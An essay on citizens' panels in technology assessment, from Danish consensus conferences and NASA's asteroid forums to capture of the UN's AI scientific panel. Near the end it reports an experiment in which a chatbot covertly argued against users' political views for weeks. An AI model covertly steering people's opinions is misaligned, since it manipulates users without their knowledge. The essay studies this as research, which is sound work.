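In participatory technology assessment, ordinary citizens study a technology, question experts about it and report to decision-makers. Organisers have run these exercises for more than thirty years, and the record helps show what a lay panel could add to an assessment of catastrophic risk from AI.

An exercise of this kind could achieve four things. It may teach participants about the subject, or improve factual judgement, for example by producing a more accurate estimate of a danger. It may also give a decision legitimacy, meaning that people have better reason to accept it as fairly made, or change the decision itself. Achieving one does not guarantee achieving another. For example, citizens could learn a great deal about a rocket in a day without making its launch safer or changing the launch director's mind.

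### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology, which has strong links to the national parliament, pioneered the best-known method, the consensus conference. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, describes how one works.

1. The organisers recruit 14 to 16 citizens from varied backgrounds and try to screen out applicants who are experts on the subject.
2. They also appoint a planning committee of six to eight professionals, who approve a written introduction to the subject, often by a science journalist.
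3. At preparatory meetings, usually over two weekends, the citizens draft their questions and choose experts from a list that the committee has drawn up.
4. At the conference, the experts answer the questions in public.
5. The citizens write a statement of the views they share, and the organisers send it to politicians and other interested people.

In a consensus conference, the citizens reach a consensus among themselves, whether or not the experts agree. The citizens write their questions before the experts speak, which gives them some control over how the issue is framed. But a committee approves their reading material and suggests which experts they hear. By 2002, organisers had held about 50 such conferences worldwide, including in Britain, New Zealand and Japan.

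### Citizens question the economists

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a four-day conference on environmental economics, which puts prices on things like clean air and wildlife so that governments can weigh them against other spending. The subject was already political. A government elected in 2001 had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute that relied on this kind of analysis. Its director was Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted.

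Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist and a representative of a conservation group. The citizens concluded that environmental economics could be a useful tool under certain conditions. They wanted economists to state their uncertainties publicly and politicians to remain responsible for the goals of environmental policy.

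They also noticed that the economists disagreed about the discount rate, the percentage by which an analysis reduces the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. The choice of rate can decide the result. At 3% a year, damage of 100 million kroner in fifty years counts as about 23 million today, and at 6% as about 5 million. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would count the damage in full. This forced the economists to argue about the rate in front of the citizens, who might otherwise have taken it for a technical detail.

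Blok thinks the main benefit of such conferences is that experts have to defend assumptions they rarely discuss outside their field, and citizens can see where the experts disagree. The economists' two most effective critics were the sociologist and a natural scientist, who both understood the technical details. The economists could easily dismiss the speakers on ethics and conservation as vague.

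The citizens clearly learned something, but it is harder to tell whether they judged the facts well. Parts of the sociologist's talk reappeared almost word for word in their statement, but she may have had the best arguments or just been the best speaker. The project's coordinator told Blok that the citizens lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen. Failing to listen is a reason to doubt an expert's policy advice, but a weak reason to doubt a calculation. Blok could not attend the citizens' private discussions, so he had to infer from their statement whom they had believed.

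The citizens also wanted specialists from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine to help design and review economic analyses. They did not propose a role in this work for lay people like themselves.

Their statement apparently had little influence on politicians. The parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss it, which the coordinator called unusual and disappointing. Blok suggests that the government had already committed itself to environmental economics.

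*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) looked at influence more broadly. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and reported a representative poll on whether the public knew about the conferences. He concluded that citizens' participation should help elected institutions to assess technology but should not replace their work. He also thought participation more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate. A survey can reasonably show whether politicians noticed a conference, but people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. Public awareness doesn't establish legitimacy either, since someone can know about a conference and think it a waste of money.

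### The NASA asteroid forums

The well-documented exercise that came closest to addressing catastrophic risk was a pair of forums about asteroids in November 2014. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone on Earth, as some people fear AI could. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and study the effects of past impacts, so the participants had much firmer facts than a panel on AI would have.

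NASA asked for outside ideas on how to find dangerous asteroids and how to bring all or part of one into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology), a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers, had three days to respond. It offered to run pilot forums for under $200,000, according to *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* in Issues in Science and Technology, in which organisers, NASA staff and participants recall the project. At that price, the forums would have cost at most about $1,100 per participant.

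*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) is the organisers' own account of the forums. The organisers advertised through the press, social media and Craigslist, and 286 people applied in Phoenix and 180 in Boston. They chose participants to match the make-up of each state's population as closely as they could, and gave lower priority to people with links to NASA or space campaigns. Ninety-eight people attended in Phoenix and 88 in Boston, and each was paid $100.

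This group was more varied than the one a space conference would attract, but its members were still volunteers. People without a high-school education made up 14.6% of Arizona's population but 1% of the applicants in Phoenix, so selecting among the applicants could not fully correct the imbalance. The participants' strongest reason for coming was to learn about NASA's future missions, and influencing decisions mattered less to them.

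Each forum lasted a day. Participants received background papers in advance, and the day began with a 40-minute planetarium show. They then sat in groups of six to eight, each with a trained facilitator, for four sessions on detecting asteroids, stopping them, choosing between two missions and planning a journey to Mars. Each session opened with a short video, followed by a discussion during which participants could send questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone. Participants then voted individually and wrote down their reasons.

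ECAST wrote the materials, and NASA managers reviewed the outlines. Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch, complained in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* (2015) that participants saw only NASA's side. He pointed out that Congress and many planetary scientists doubted that the asteroid mission was worthwhile. NASA's staff did steer the forums towards how to capture an asteroid rather than whether to. Some participants noticed a similar gap in the Mars session, and one said, "I don't recall hearing a purpose for this."

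Participants still agreed that the information was unbiased, with an average rating of 2.11 on a scale from 1 (absolutely agree) to 7 (absolutely disagree). This is only modestly reassuring, because people new to a subject can recognise a loaded sentence more easily than a missing argument.

### What the participants chose

| Question | Most popular answer | Phoenix | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should we look for asteroids? | Telescopes in space | 87.8% | 88.6% |
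| Which asteroid mission is better? | Collect a boulder from a large asteroid | 62.4% | 90.7% |
| What should come first at Mars? | Astronauts in orbit, robots on the surface | 40.2% | 57.3% |

Participants voted overwhelmingly for space telescopes, but the vote does not show how much they would sacrifice for them, because they did not have to give anything up. The background material put the price at about $500 million per telescope, compared with about $50 million a year for more observatories on the ground. Tomblin and colleagues acknowledge that the session did not focus on cost, and suggest that a future forum could ask people to choose between asteroid defence and other public spending.

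The Mars result depended on how the organisers had divided the options. Across both cities, the most popular option was keeping astronauts in orbit, which 48% of participants preferred. The other 52% wanted people to land on Mars but were split between a short visit and a permanent colony. Someone writing a short summary for an official could truthfully report either that orbit won or that most participants wanted a landing.

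The session on stopping asteroids was the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Participants considered ten scenarios and could choose one or more of four methods: preparing people on the ground, slowly pulling the asteroid off course with a spacecraft's gravity, hitting it with a spacecraft, or using a nuclear explosion. In the first scenario, an object 25 to 100 metres across had a 75% chance of hitting the Earth in four years. Most participants were reluctant to use nuclear weapons unless the asteroid was large enough to devastate a continent or the whole planet, and a few refused even then.

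Across all the scenarios, the nuclear option was the most popular, which surprised the organisers. The option also seems to have changed participants' views on who should be in charge. In the session on detection, they had mostly favoured an international partnership led by the United States, but after discussing nuclear weapons they moved towards an international group that included NASA. Of the 27 written answers on the first scenario that mentioned governance, 26 concerned nuclear weapons, and many participants worried that using them would cause conflict between countries.

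### How much did they learn, and did they judge well?

The participants filled in the same survey before and after the forum. Their answers changed significantly on nine of 11 statements about interest and knowledge. For example, the average response to "I am aware that there is an international near earth object detection network" moved from 3.14 to 1.73, where 1 means absolutely agree. Their answers also changed significantly on five of 15 statements about attitudes, and these changes included greater support for international cooperation.

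These results are good evidence that participants thought they had learned something, but weaker evidence of how much they had learned, because the survey asked them to rate their own knowledge and did not test it. A quiz, taken again a few months later, would have shown how much they understood and remembered. *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* (Hennen, 2012) cites several evaluations of other exercises that found lay people can handle expert knowledge rationally and use it to develop their own positions. Learning therefore has the most consistent support of the four possible achievements.

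Participants at the NASA forums also raised concerns that were not in their background papers. Tomblin and colleagues counted 18 of these in the first scenario and its variations, such as the failure of a rocket carrying a nuclear weapon, and how the right method might depend on whether the asteroid was solid or a pile of rubble. NASA's engineers had presumably thought of most of them already. The list shows that people who had studied the subject for a day could find serious difficulties, but not that they found any that specialists had missed.

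The participants also made mistakes, especially about probability. One wrote that a lower chance of impact "actually makes strategy even more certain because lower probability". Some believed that a nuclear explosion was sure to work. Others kept worrying about radiation after NASA's experts had told them that an explosion in space would not contaminate the Earth.

Tomblin and colleagues judge another answer too harshly when they cite it as an example of misunderstanding. The participant argued that because no method was certain to work, using all three chosen methods would improve the chances. This is correct if the methods do not interfere with one another. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

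The errors about probability matter for any lay panel on AI, because nearly every important claim it would assess is uncertain. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, educated members of the public scored far below most other participants. The NASA forums did not test whether a day of briefing would close that gap, since nobody asked forum participants for forecasts that could be checked against later events. The forums therefore provide almost no evidence that lay deliberation makes factual judgements more accurate.

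There is a little more evidence about legitimacy. Participants were highly satisfied with the day and afterwards expected decision-makers to pay attention to the results, though people in Boston were less confident than people in Phoenix. But the legitimacy of a decision also depends on many people who did not attend. A survey asking other Americans whether hearing about the forums made them trust NASA's choice more would have tested this directly. Participants didn't think citizen involvement made experts unnecessary. They were almost exactly neutral, at 3.98 on a seven-point scale, on whether experts alone should decide complex technical questions.

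### Did the forums change NASA's decision?

NASA was choosing between two versions of its Asteroid Redirect Mission. In Option A, a robotic spacecraft would capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across in an inflatable bag. In Option B, it would collect a boulder from a much larger asteroid. Of the 179 participants who voted, 76% preferred Option B. ECAST sent NASA an interim report on 1 December 2014, and in March 2015 NASA chose Option B.

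The agreement is weak evidence that the forums influenced NASA, because NASA had strong technical reasons for the same choice. Robert Lightfoot, the NASA official who announced the decision, said that a large asteroid would offer many boulders to choose from, which reduced the risk of failure. He added that the technology would be more useful for Mars and that the mission could show how the spacecraft's gravity shifted the asteroid's path, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Chooses Plucky Option B for Asteroid Redirect Mission* reported. Option A also had few suitable targets, according to SpaceNews.

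The citizens and NASA may also have agreed because they had the same information. The background material described Option B as better for planetary defence, which was one of the participants' three highest goals for the mission. One participant said, "NASA wants us to select Option B." Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, later said he had expected the public to choose Option B because it was the logical choice.

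The material was too favourable to Option B in one respect, its cost. It listed both missions at less than $1.25 billion and described their costs as essentially equal. By 17 December NASA said Option B would cost $100 million more, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Delays Asteroid Redirect Mission Concept Selection until 2015* (2014). The participants might well have chosen Option B anyway, but nobody asked them whether its advantages were worth another $100 million, a question NASA's managers then spent months considering.

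NASA's agreement with the citizens is only weak evidence that the forums influenced its choice. Suppose that NASA had an 80% chance of choosing Option B without the forums, and that the forums, if they had any influence, raised this to 90%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the forums had influence should raise that probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, after learning that NASA chose Option B. The evidence would have been much stronger if the citizens had preferred the option that NASA seemed likely to reject, and NASA had then chosen it.

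Two people who worked at NASA at the time give slightly different accounts in Issues in Science and Technology. Jason Kessler, who ran the programme that supported the forums, says that the results were not among the criteria for the decision, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Johnson would not call the public's preference the deciding factor, but thought it might have "pushed it over the threshold". Both men supported the project and were speaking about eight years later. Their accounts make it plausible that the forums had some influence, and are better evidence of it than the match between the vote and the decision.

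Cowing first argued that the advice came too late to matter, because NASA published the organisers' report in August 2015. He then added that he had been told NASA received early results before choosing. His more lasting objection is that NASA had committed itself to the asteroid mission without asking the public. The citizens could at most influence which version NASA flew.

Even this limited role required careful internal politics. For *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward*, Torres and Fowler (2022) interviewed seven people from ECAST and five from NASA about how the idea won acceptance. Its supporters met senior managers one at a time and left the likely opponents until last, when refusing would be harder. They also announced the forums quietly, because NASA's communications staff worried that public discussion might disturb agreements with Congress and the White House.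 An AI company with investors and regulators to reassure would probably have similar worries.

NASA has not repeated the experiment. Kessler attributes its success to an unusual combination of a budget, high-level support and an official instruction to try new kinds of collaboration. The Asteroid Initiative ended in 2017, so neither mission flew. According to Mahmud Farooque, ECAST's principal coordinator, other federal agencies have paid for larger exercises but have not used them in decisions about their programmes.

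### When decision-makers take notice

The European research project EUROPTA compared 16 participatory exercises in the late 1990s. Hennen, who wrote up its findings on impact, says two things mainly determined whether politicians and other groups took up the results.

The success of participatory exercises depended partly on the state of the public debate and the organiser's connection to government. Exercises received little attention if interest groups had already taken firm positions and a decision was due soon. They did better on subjects where people were still looking for ideas, which at the time included sustainable development. Academics who ran an exercise on their own initiative were mostly ignored, while the Danish Board of Technology and the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, which had a recognised role in advising politicians, were more successful.

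The Danish conference on environmental economics fits this pattern. It had a well-connected organiser, but it came after the government had taken a side. The NASA forums fit only partly. A decision was due within weeks, which should have reduced their chances of influencing it, yet NASA's leaders asked for the results. The important difference may be that NASA had not yet chosen between the two missions, and neither threatened its plans.

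EUROPTA measured whether people noticed and discussed the results, and getting people to do that is easier than changing a decision. Its findings would still help anyone planning a citizens' panel on AI. A panel on whether to halt AI development would enter a debate in which companies and campaigners already hold firm positions. A panel on how much risk a company may impose on the public might get more attention, because most companies have not published an answer to that question.

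Hennen also defends participatory technology assessment against the criticism that it has little effect on policy. He agrees that its direct influence is usually small, but points out that the same is true of independent scientific advice. Politicians hear from parties, lobbyists, officials and experts, so researchers can seldom trace a decision to any single report. He thinks it unfair to expect more influence from citizens' panels than from scientists.

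That answer is a good one for someone who accepts expert reports without asking what they have changed, but it is less persuasive to someone deciding whether to pay for a panel. An expert report that politicians ignore may still contain a correct estimate that is useful later. If a citizens' panel has no influence and hasn't been shown to improve accuracy, the main justification for its cost is what the participants learned.

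### Public relations and borrowed opinions

Critics also suspect that governments and companies use citizens' panels to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Hennen concedes that this happens. An organiser can steer a panel by choosing the question, participants, experts or moderator. Hennen replies that scientists sometimes commit fraud too, and that people respond by enforcing the rules of science, not by abandoning it. For panels, he thinks the independence of the institution in charge matters most.

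His best evidence is that panels often disappoint powerful groups. He cites a study by John Dryzek and colleagues of seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. In every case, the citizens were more cautious than scientists and industry had hoped, and asked for stricter regulation. This shows that sponsors can't always get the answer they want, but they may ignore an unwelcome answer, and a company could publicise the panels that agree with it and say little about the others.

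A more difficult criticism is that experts distort what lay people think. Critics say that citizens arrive with their own concerns, spend days listening to specialists and end up repeating what they hear. Hennen replies that there is no pure lay opinion to protect. People who know nothing about a technology depend completely on experts, and can form an independent view only by learning enough to question what experts tell them. He regards it as a success when participants give up a naive belief after discussing it. Members of an Austrian panel came to feel that they knew too much to speak for the general public any longer, and Hennen thinks they had understood their role well.

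Hennen is right that a change of mind is not a sign of manipulation, but an observer still needs some way to tell whether citizens have weighed an argument or deferred to an impressive speaker. Organisers could test this by running two similar panels on the same question with different experts. Similar conclusions would suggest that the choice of speakers had little influence, but if each panel agreed with the experts who had briefed it, the results would mainly reflect how persuasive those experts were.

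The two NASA forums used the same materials, yet support for Option B was 28 percentage points higher in Boston than in Phoenix. All 12 tables in Boston chose it, compared with nine of 15 in Phoenix. The participants differed, and the European Space Agency's comet mission was in the news between the two events. Discussion may also have drawn people at each table towards the same answer, which would make 179 votes much weaker evidence than 179 independent opinions. Whatever the explanation, a government that had held only one forum would have misjudged how firm the public's preference was.

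The Austrian panel's worry also suggests that learning can weaken a citizens' panel's legitimacy. Such a panel can claim to represent the public because its members resemble everyone else, but this becomes less true as they learn. People outside the panel may accept the conclusions of well-informed fellow citizens, or may see the members as one more group of experts. Publishing the panel's reasons would help, since others could then follow how its members changed their minds.

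### Evidence from environmental decisions

The broadest evidence that participation can improve decisions comes from environmental policy. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), Thomas Beierle used 239 published case studies to score the quality of environmental decisions that people with a stake in the outcome had helped to make. In most cases, he found evidence that the participants had improved on the existing situation and contributed new information, ideas or analysis. More intensive processes, such as those that aimed at agreement, tended to score higher.

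This supports the claim that outsiders can add useful knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary citizens. Many stakeholders are local residents, companies or conservation groups who know a particular river or forest well, as the Cumbrian farmers knew their hills. Beierle also had to rely on what the case studies reported, and people may be more inclined to write about a process that went well. Probably few of the cases could be compared with a similar decision made without participation.

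In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the wider research in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. It concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when done well, but can make matters worse when done badly. The panel named conditions for doing it well that anyone can check before the outcome is known, including a clear purpose, enough money and staff, and a commitment by the responsible agency to use what it learns.

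Both reviews concern problems that recur and give people feedback. A community that helps plan a lake clean-up can see a few years later whether the fish have returned. Nobody could judge a panel's advice on human extinction that way, so the environmental evidence applies better to smaller AI failures, such as a faulty system in a hospital, than to the largest risks.

### Asking the public about AI

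AI developers have mostly asked the public about values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. Anthropic then trained an experimental model to follow the rules that won broad support, so the public's influence on that model is much clearer than the forums' influence on NASA.

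The participants did not hear evidence from opposing experts or discuss it face to face, as the Danish panels did. They also did not estimate how likely any harm was. They had direct influence over how one model should behave, but their votes do not show whether a lay panel could judge the chance of a catastrophe or decide how much of that risk to accept.

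## Whether wider membership dilutes judgement or invites capture

Adding people to a risk panel can make its conclusions worse in two ways. It can dilute judgement if newcomers who know less about the question pull an estimate away from the truth. It can also invite capture if people with a stake in the answer use the extra seats to steer it. Small panels of specialists can also be captured, usually through their employers and funders.

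### When extra members help an estimate

Suppose four model testers estimate how many of 100 simulated attacks on a hospital network a new model will complete. They answer 30, 33, 35 and 38, an average of 34. The model completes 40, so their average was 6 too low. The table shows what would have happened if four people with no testing experience had joined them.

| Newcomers' errors | Newcomers' answers | Average of all eight | Distance from 40 |
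|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10, 35, 60, 75 | 39.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared | 70, 75, 80, 95 | 57 | 17 |

In the first case, the newcomers miss by 22.5 on average, and the testers by only 6. But the newcomers' errors go in different directions, and their average guess of 45 happens to offset the testers' habit of guessing low. In the second case, all four have watched the same alarming video of an AI attack, so they all guess high. The median would be 54, so using it instead of the average would hardly help.

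The first result needed some luck, but there is a general rule behind it. If the members of a group share an error of b, and each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error of the average of n answers is

b² + s²/n.

Adding members to a panel reduces the effect of their independent errors on the average estimate, but not the effect of errors they share. The average of four testers with a shared error of 6 and independent errors of 8 would typically miss by about 7. The average of forty newcomers with independent errors of 25 and no shared error would miss by only about 4. But if the newcomers also shared an error of 20, their average would miss by about 20, even with a thousand of them.

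Pooling many informed answers often works well for questions about the next year or two, as it did in the 2022 forecasting tournament. It is less reliable for questions about extinction, where the wording can push everyone's answer in the same direction, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public. Asking more people would not correct that shared error. Critics of wide participation are therefore right to keep quick public guesses out of an average of long-range probabilities.

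But this kind of dilution depends on averaging, so it does not arise when outsiders only point out possible mistakes, such as a backup system the testers left out of their simulation.

### South Africa's AIDS panel

In 2000, South African President Thabo Mbeki appointed an advisory panel on AIDS and gave about half the seats to people who denied that HIV causes the disease. The best known was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had done respected research on retroviruses, the family of viruses that includes HIV. Requiring members to have qualifications in the relevant science would not have kept him out.

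That July, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". The panel still could not agree, and its 2001 report gave two sets of recommendations, one from each side. The deniers' set rejected antiretroviral drugs. Someone who read only that report would have thought scientists were evenly divided.

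Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment South Africa provided between 2000 and 2005 with what they thought it could feasibly have provided. They concluded that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because their mothers did not receive a preventive drug. Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the Scientific Governance of Medicine in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, instead compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. She estimated that 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had given out the drugs as quickly as that province did.

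Both figures measure the harm done by the government's policy, and nobody knows how much of that harm the panel caused. Mbeki doubted the standard account of AIDS before he appointed the panel, and he might have delayed treatment anyway. But the panel gave him a respectable reason to treat a settled question as open.

Ordinary citizens did not cause this failure. Most of the deniers on the panel had scientific or medical training, while many members of the Treatment Action Campaign, which fought for the drugs, had none. The campaigners accepted the medical evidence and took the government to court. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the preventive drug available in public hospitals and clinics. The case is a warning against letting a politician who already holds a view choose the experts, and against giving a tiny minority half the seats.

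The second warning is harder to apply to AI. By 2000 doctors had seen people fall ill after receiving infected blood, and had kept patients alive with drugs that suppress the virus. Nobody has evidence of that kind about human extinction by AI, so an organiser who excluded everyone outside the "consensus" would mostly be choosing a side. The comparison is much closer for a narrower claim, such as whether a model can complete a certain cyberattack, and a panel need not include someone who denies a result that several teams have reproduced.

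### How industries manufactured doubt

Companies have sometimes created the appearance of a divided field on purpose. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described this aim with the words "Doubt is our product". In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response. On the advice of a public-relations firm, they set up a research committee and announced it in more than 400 newspapers. The committee paid scientists to do real research, much of it into other possible causes of cancer, so the companies could truthfully say that scientists were still investigating.

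*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traces the same methods, and some of the same scientists, through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. These methods work because a company can avoid regulation by keeping the argument going, even if it never wins.

Suppose a government will act once 90% of its advisers agree that a product is dangerous, and 19 of its 20 advisers (95%) do. The industry then complains that the panel lacks balance and gets seats for five scientists who disagree. Agreement falls to 19 out of 25, or 76%, and the government waits, although nobody has learned anything new about the product.

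Journalists can produce the same effect without meaning to. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In 53% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it, though climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first. An organiser who invites one speaker from each side of an issue makes the same choice.

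An AI company could exploit wide participation by paying for research that treats catastrophe as a distraction, then demanding that a panel include the researchers. This would be hard to detect, because many people sincerely hold that view and have never taken a company's money. AI researchers also disagreed widely before any company had much reason to encourage disagreement. An organiser can at least ask who pays a dissenter, and whether the dissenter has said what evidence would change their mind. Duesberg's funding would have revealed little, but by 2000 he had more than a decade of contrary evidence to answer.

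### Capture of small groups

The people who pay insiders can still influence a panel that excludes outsiders. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined studies comparing drug and device research by funding source. Researchers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer paid. Some of that difference may arise because companies fund trials of products they expect to work, but readers of the results have no easy way to remove the difference.

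AI evaluation has fewer studies to compare, so critics have looked at evaluators' connections instead. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. One of the letter's conditions was that the evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with AI companies and with charities in the effective altruism movement.

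One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a university centre that received effective altruist funding, and a programme director at a philanthropic organisation in the movement. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced much of the best evidence on how well people predict AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the inspectors had the same sort of career.

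Bak-Coleman borrows a good test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a conflict. Many outsiders probably would. But connections show only an opportunity for bias, and Bak-Coleman does not identify an evaluator who softened a finding. It is also unclear which way the bias would likely run. A donor with shares in an AI company gains from a reassuring report, while a movement that fears extinction may prefer an alarming one. Giving the same model to evaluators with different funders and comparing their results would be more informative.

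### Capture of wide panels

An organisation would find it harder to buy influence over a wide panel, because the members have many different employers, but easier to pack the panel with its own supporters. If anyone may attend, the people who come will mostly be those whose organisation pays for their time or who already feel strongly. An AI company can send a dozen well-prepared employees to every public meeting, while a nurse has to take a day off to attend one.

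Industry is sometimes represented openly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the new AI for Good Global Commission, which includes both company heads and heads of state. It is plainly not an independent assessor, so its conflicts of interest are less dangerous than hidden ones.

Random selection keeps organised groups from taking over a panel, but its members still have to learn about the subject from someone. The citizens at NASA's asteroid forums relied on background papers that presented one option too favourably, and most of them chose that option. AI chatbots make this problem more serious, because a panel member with an evening to prepare may well ask for help from one built by an AI company.

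In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert and open persuasion by a chatbot in an experiment with 3,160 participants. The chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, and after eight weeks opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

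An organiser should therefore worry more about a fluent, one-sided briefing that nobody challenges than about a slight slant in a chatbot's everyday answers. In the experiment, one conversation had an effect of 21 points. The effect would probably be smaller on a panel, which hears more than one speaker, and people who change their minds may be moving towards the truth. The experiment also concerned economic policy, and people may be easier or harder to move on AI catastrophe. But the effect is large enough that organisers should find out which tools their members use and give an opposing expert the chance to reply.

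### The UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has faced pressure from both governments and companies. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarise research each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places. Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies had reviewed the candidates.

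Governments appointed the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint that the panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". An American delegate also objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

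The members elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa knows a great deal about disinformation and has faced it in her work, experience that most technical specialists lack. But the panel is diverse mainly in geography. Most people on the United Nations' *Panel Members* list are computer scientists or AI researchers. The exceptions include a philosopher, a physicist and a specialist in children's rights, but no member's biography describes a career in accident investigation or emergency planning.

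Four members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, doubts that the panel can be independent of the industry with these members on it. Other members also have business interests. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, for example, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud.

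How much influence four company employees have on a panel of 40 depends on how the panel makes decisions. If it averaged its members' estimates of a risk, and the four said 1% while the other 36 said 5%, the result would be 4.6%, close to what it would have been without them. If every member had to accept every sentence, any one of the four could hold up a sentence that their employer disliked. In the debate over the appointments, Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

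The members chose something between these two rules in their first report, in July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that this smooths over the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. They are right that a minister cannot tell from the report whether three or nineteen members objected to a passage. A larger panel is more likely to lose clarity in this way, because more people have to accept the same wording.

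### Who the panel depends on

The rules on panel members' interests became stricter as governments negotiated them. A June 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose them when nominated and to keep the information up to date. It also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This stops one company from dominating the panel but doesn't limit how many members come from the industry as a whole.

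The panel's secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for contributions without which it could not have done its work. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the July report did not give the amounts or conditions of these contributions, or include members' declarations of interests. They said this was "not evidence of capture". They had interests of their own, since one of them had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the outlet that published them had received Omidyar money.

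Their best argument is that panels depend on industry for evidence. The panel warned that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on figures from developers, or from organisations close to them, to describe what AI can do. A panel whose members had no ties to industry would have the same difficulty, since few other people can test the most capable models.

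The controversy grew in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it was assessing, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the British news outlet Byline Times investigated.

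A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a job at the company. How much it matters depends on whether the money reached a member, a member's institute or the panel's staff, and on whether the donor still stood to profit. Acknowledging a conflict also doesn't mean admitting that it influenced the report. Still, a panel valued mainly for its independence loses some credibility when the public learns of a conflict from a journalist.

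In its general defence of the panel, the UN had already said that members serve as individuals and must disclose their interests, and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval. The members made a similar case in July, saying that each had promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and that the people who helped them draft the report answered to the panel on its content. Two months after the Byline Times investigation, Kahl (2026) wrote in *One Expert, Many Seats* that officials had assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and had agreed on recusal or other measures where necessary. He considered the panel an example of how to do this well.

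These answers deal with secret instructions and unexamined conflicts. They are weaker when a member shares a donor's outlook without being instructed, and they still require outsiders to trust the officials who read the declarations. Kahl disagrees with Tucker's group less than it appears, because he is describing whether someone examined the conflicts and the group is asking whether anyone else can.

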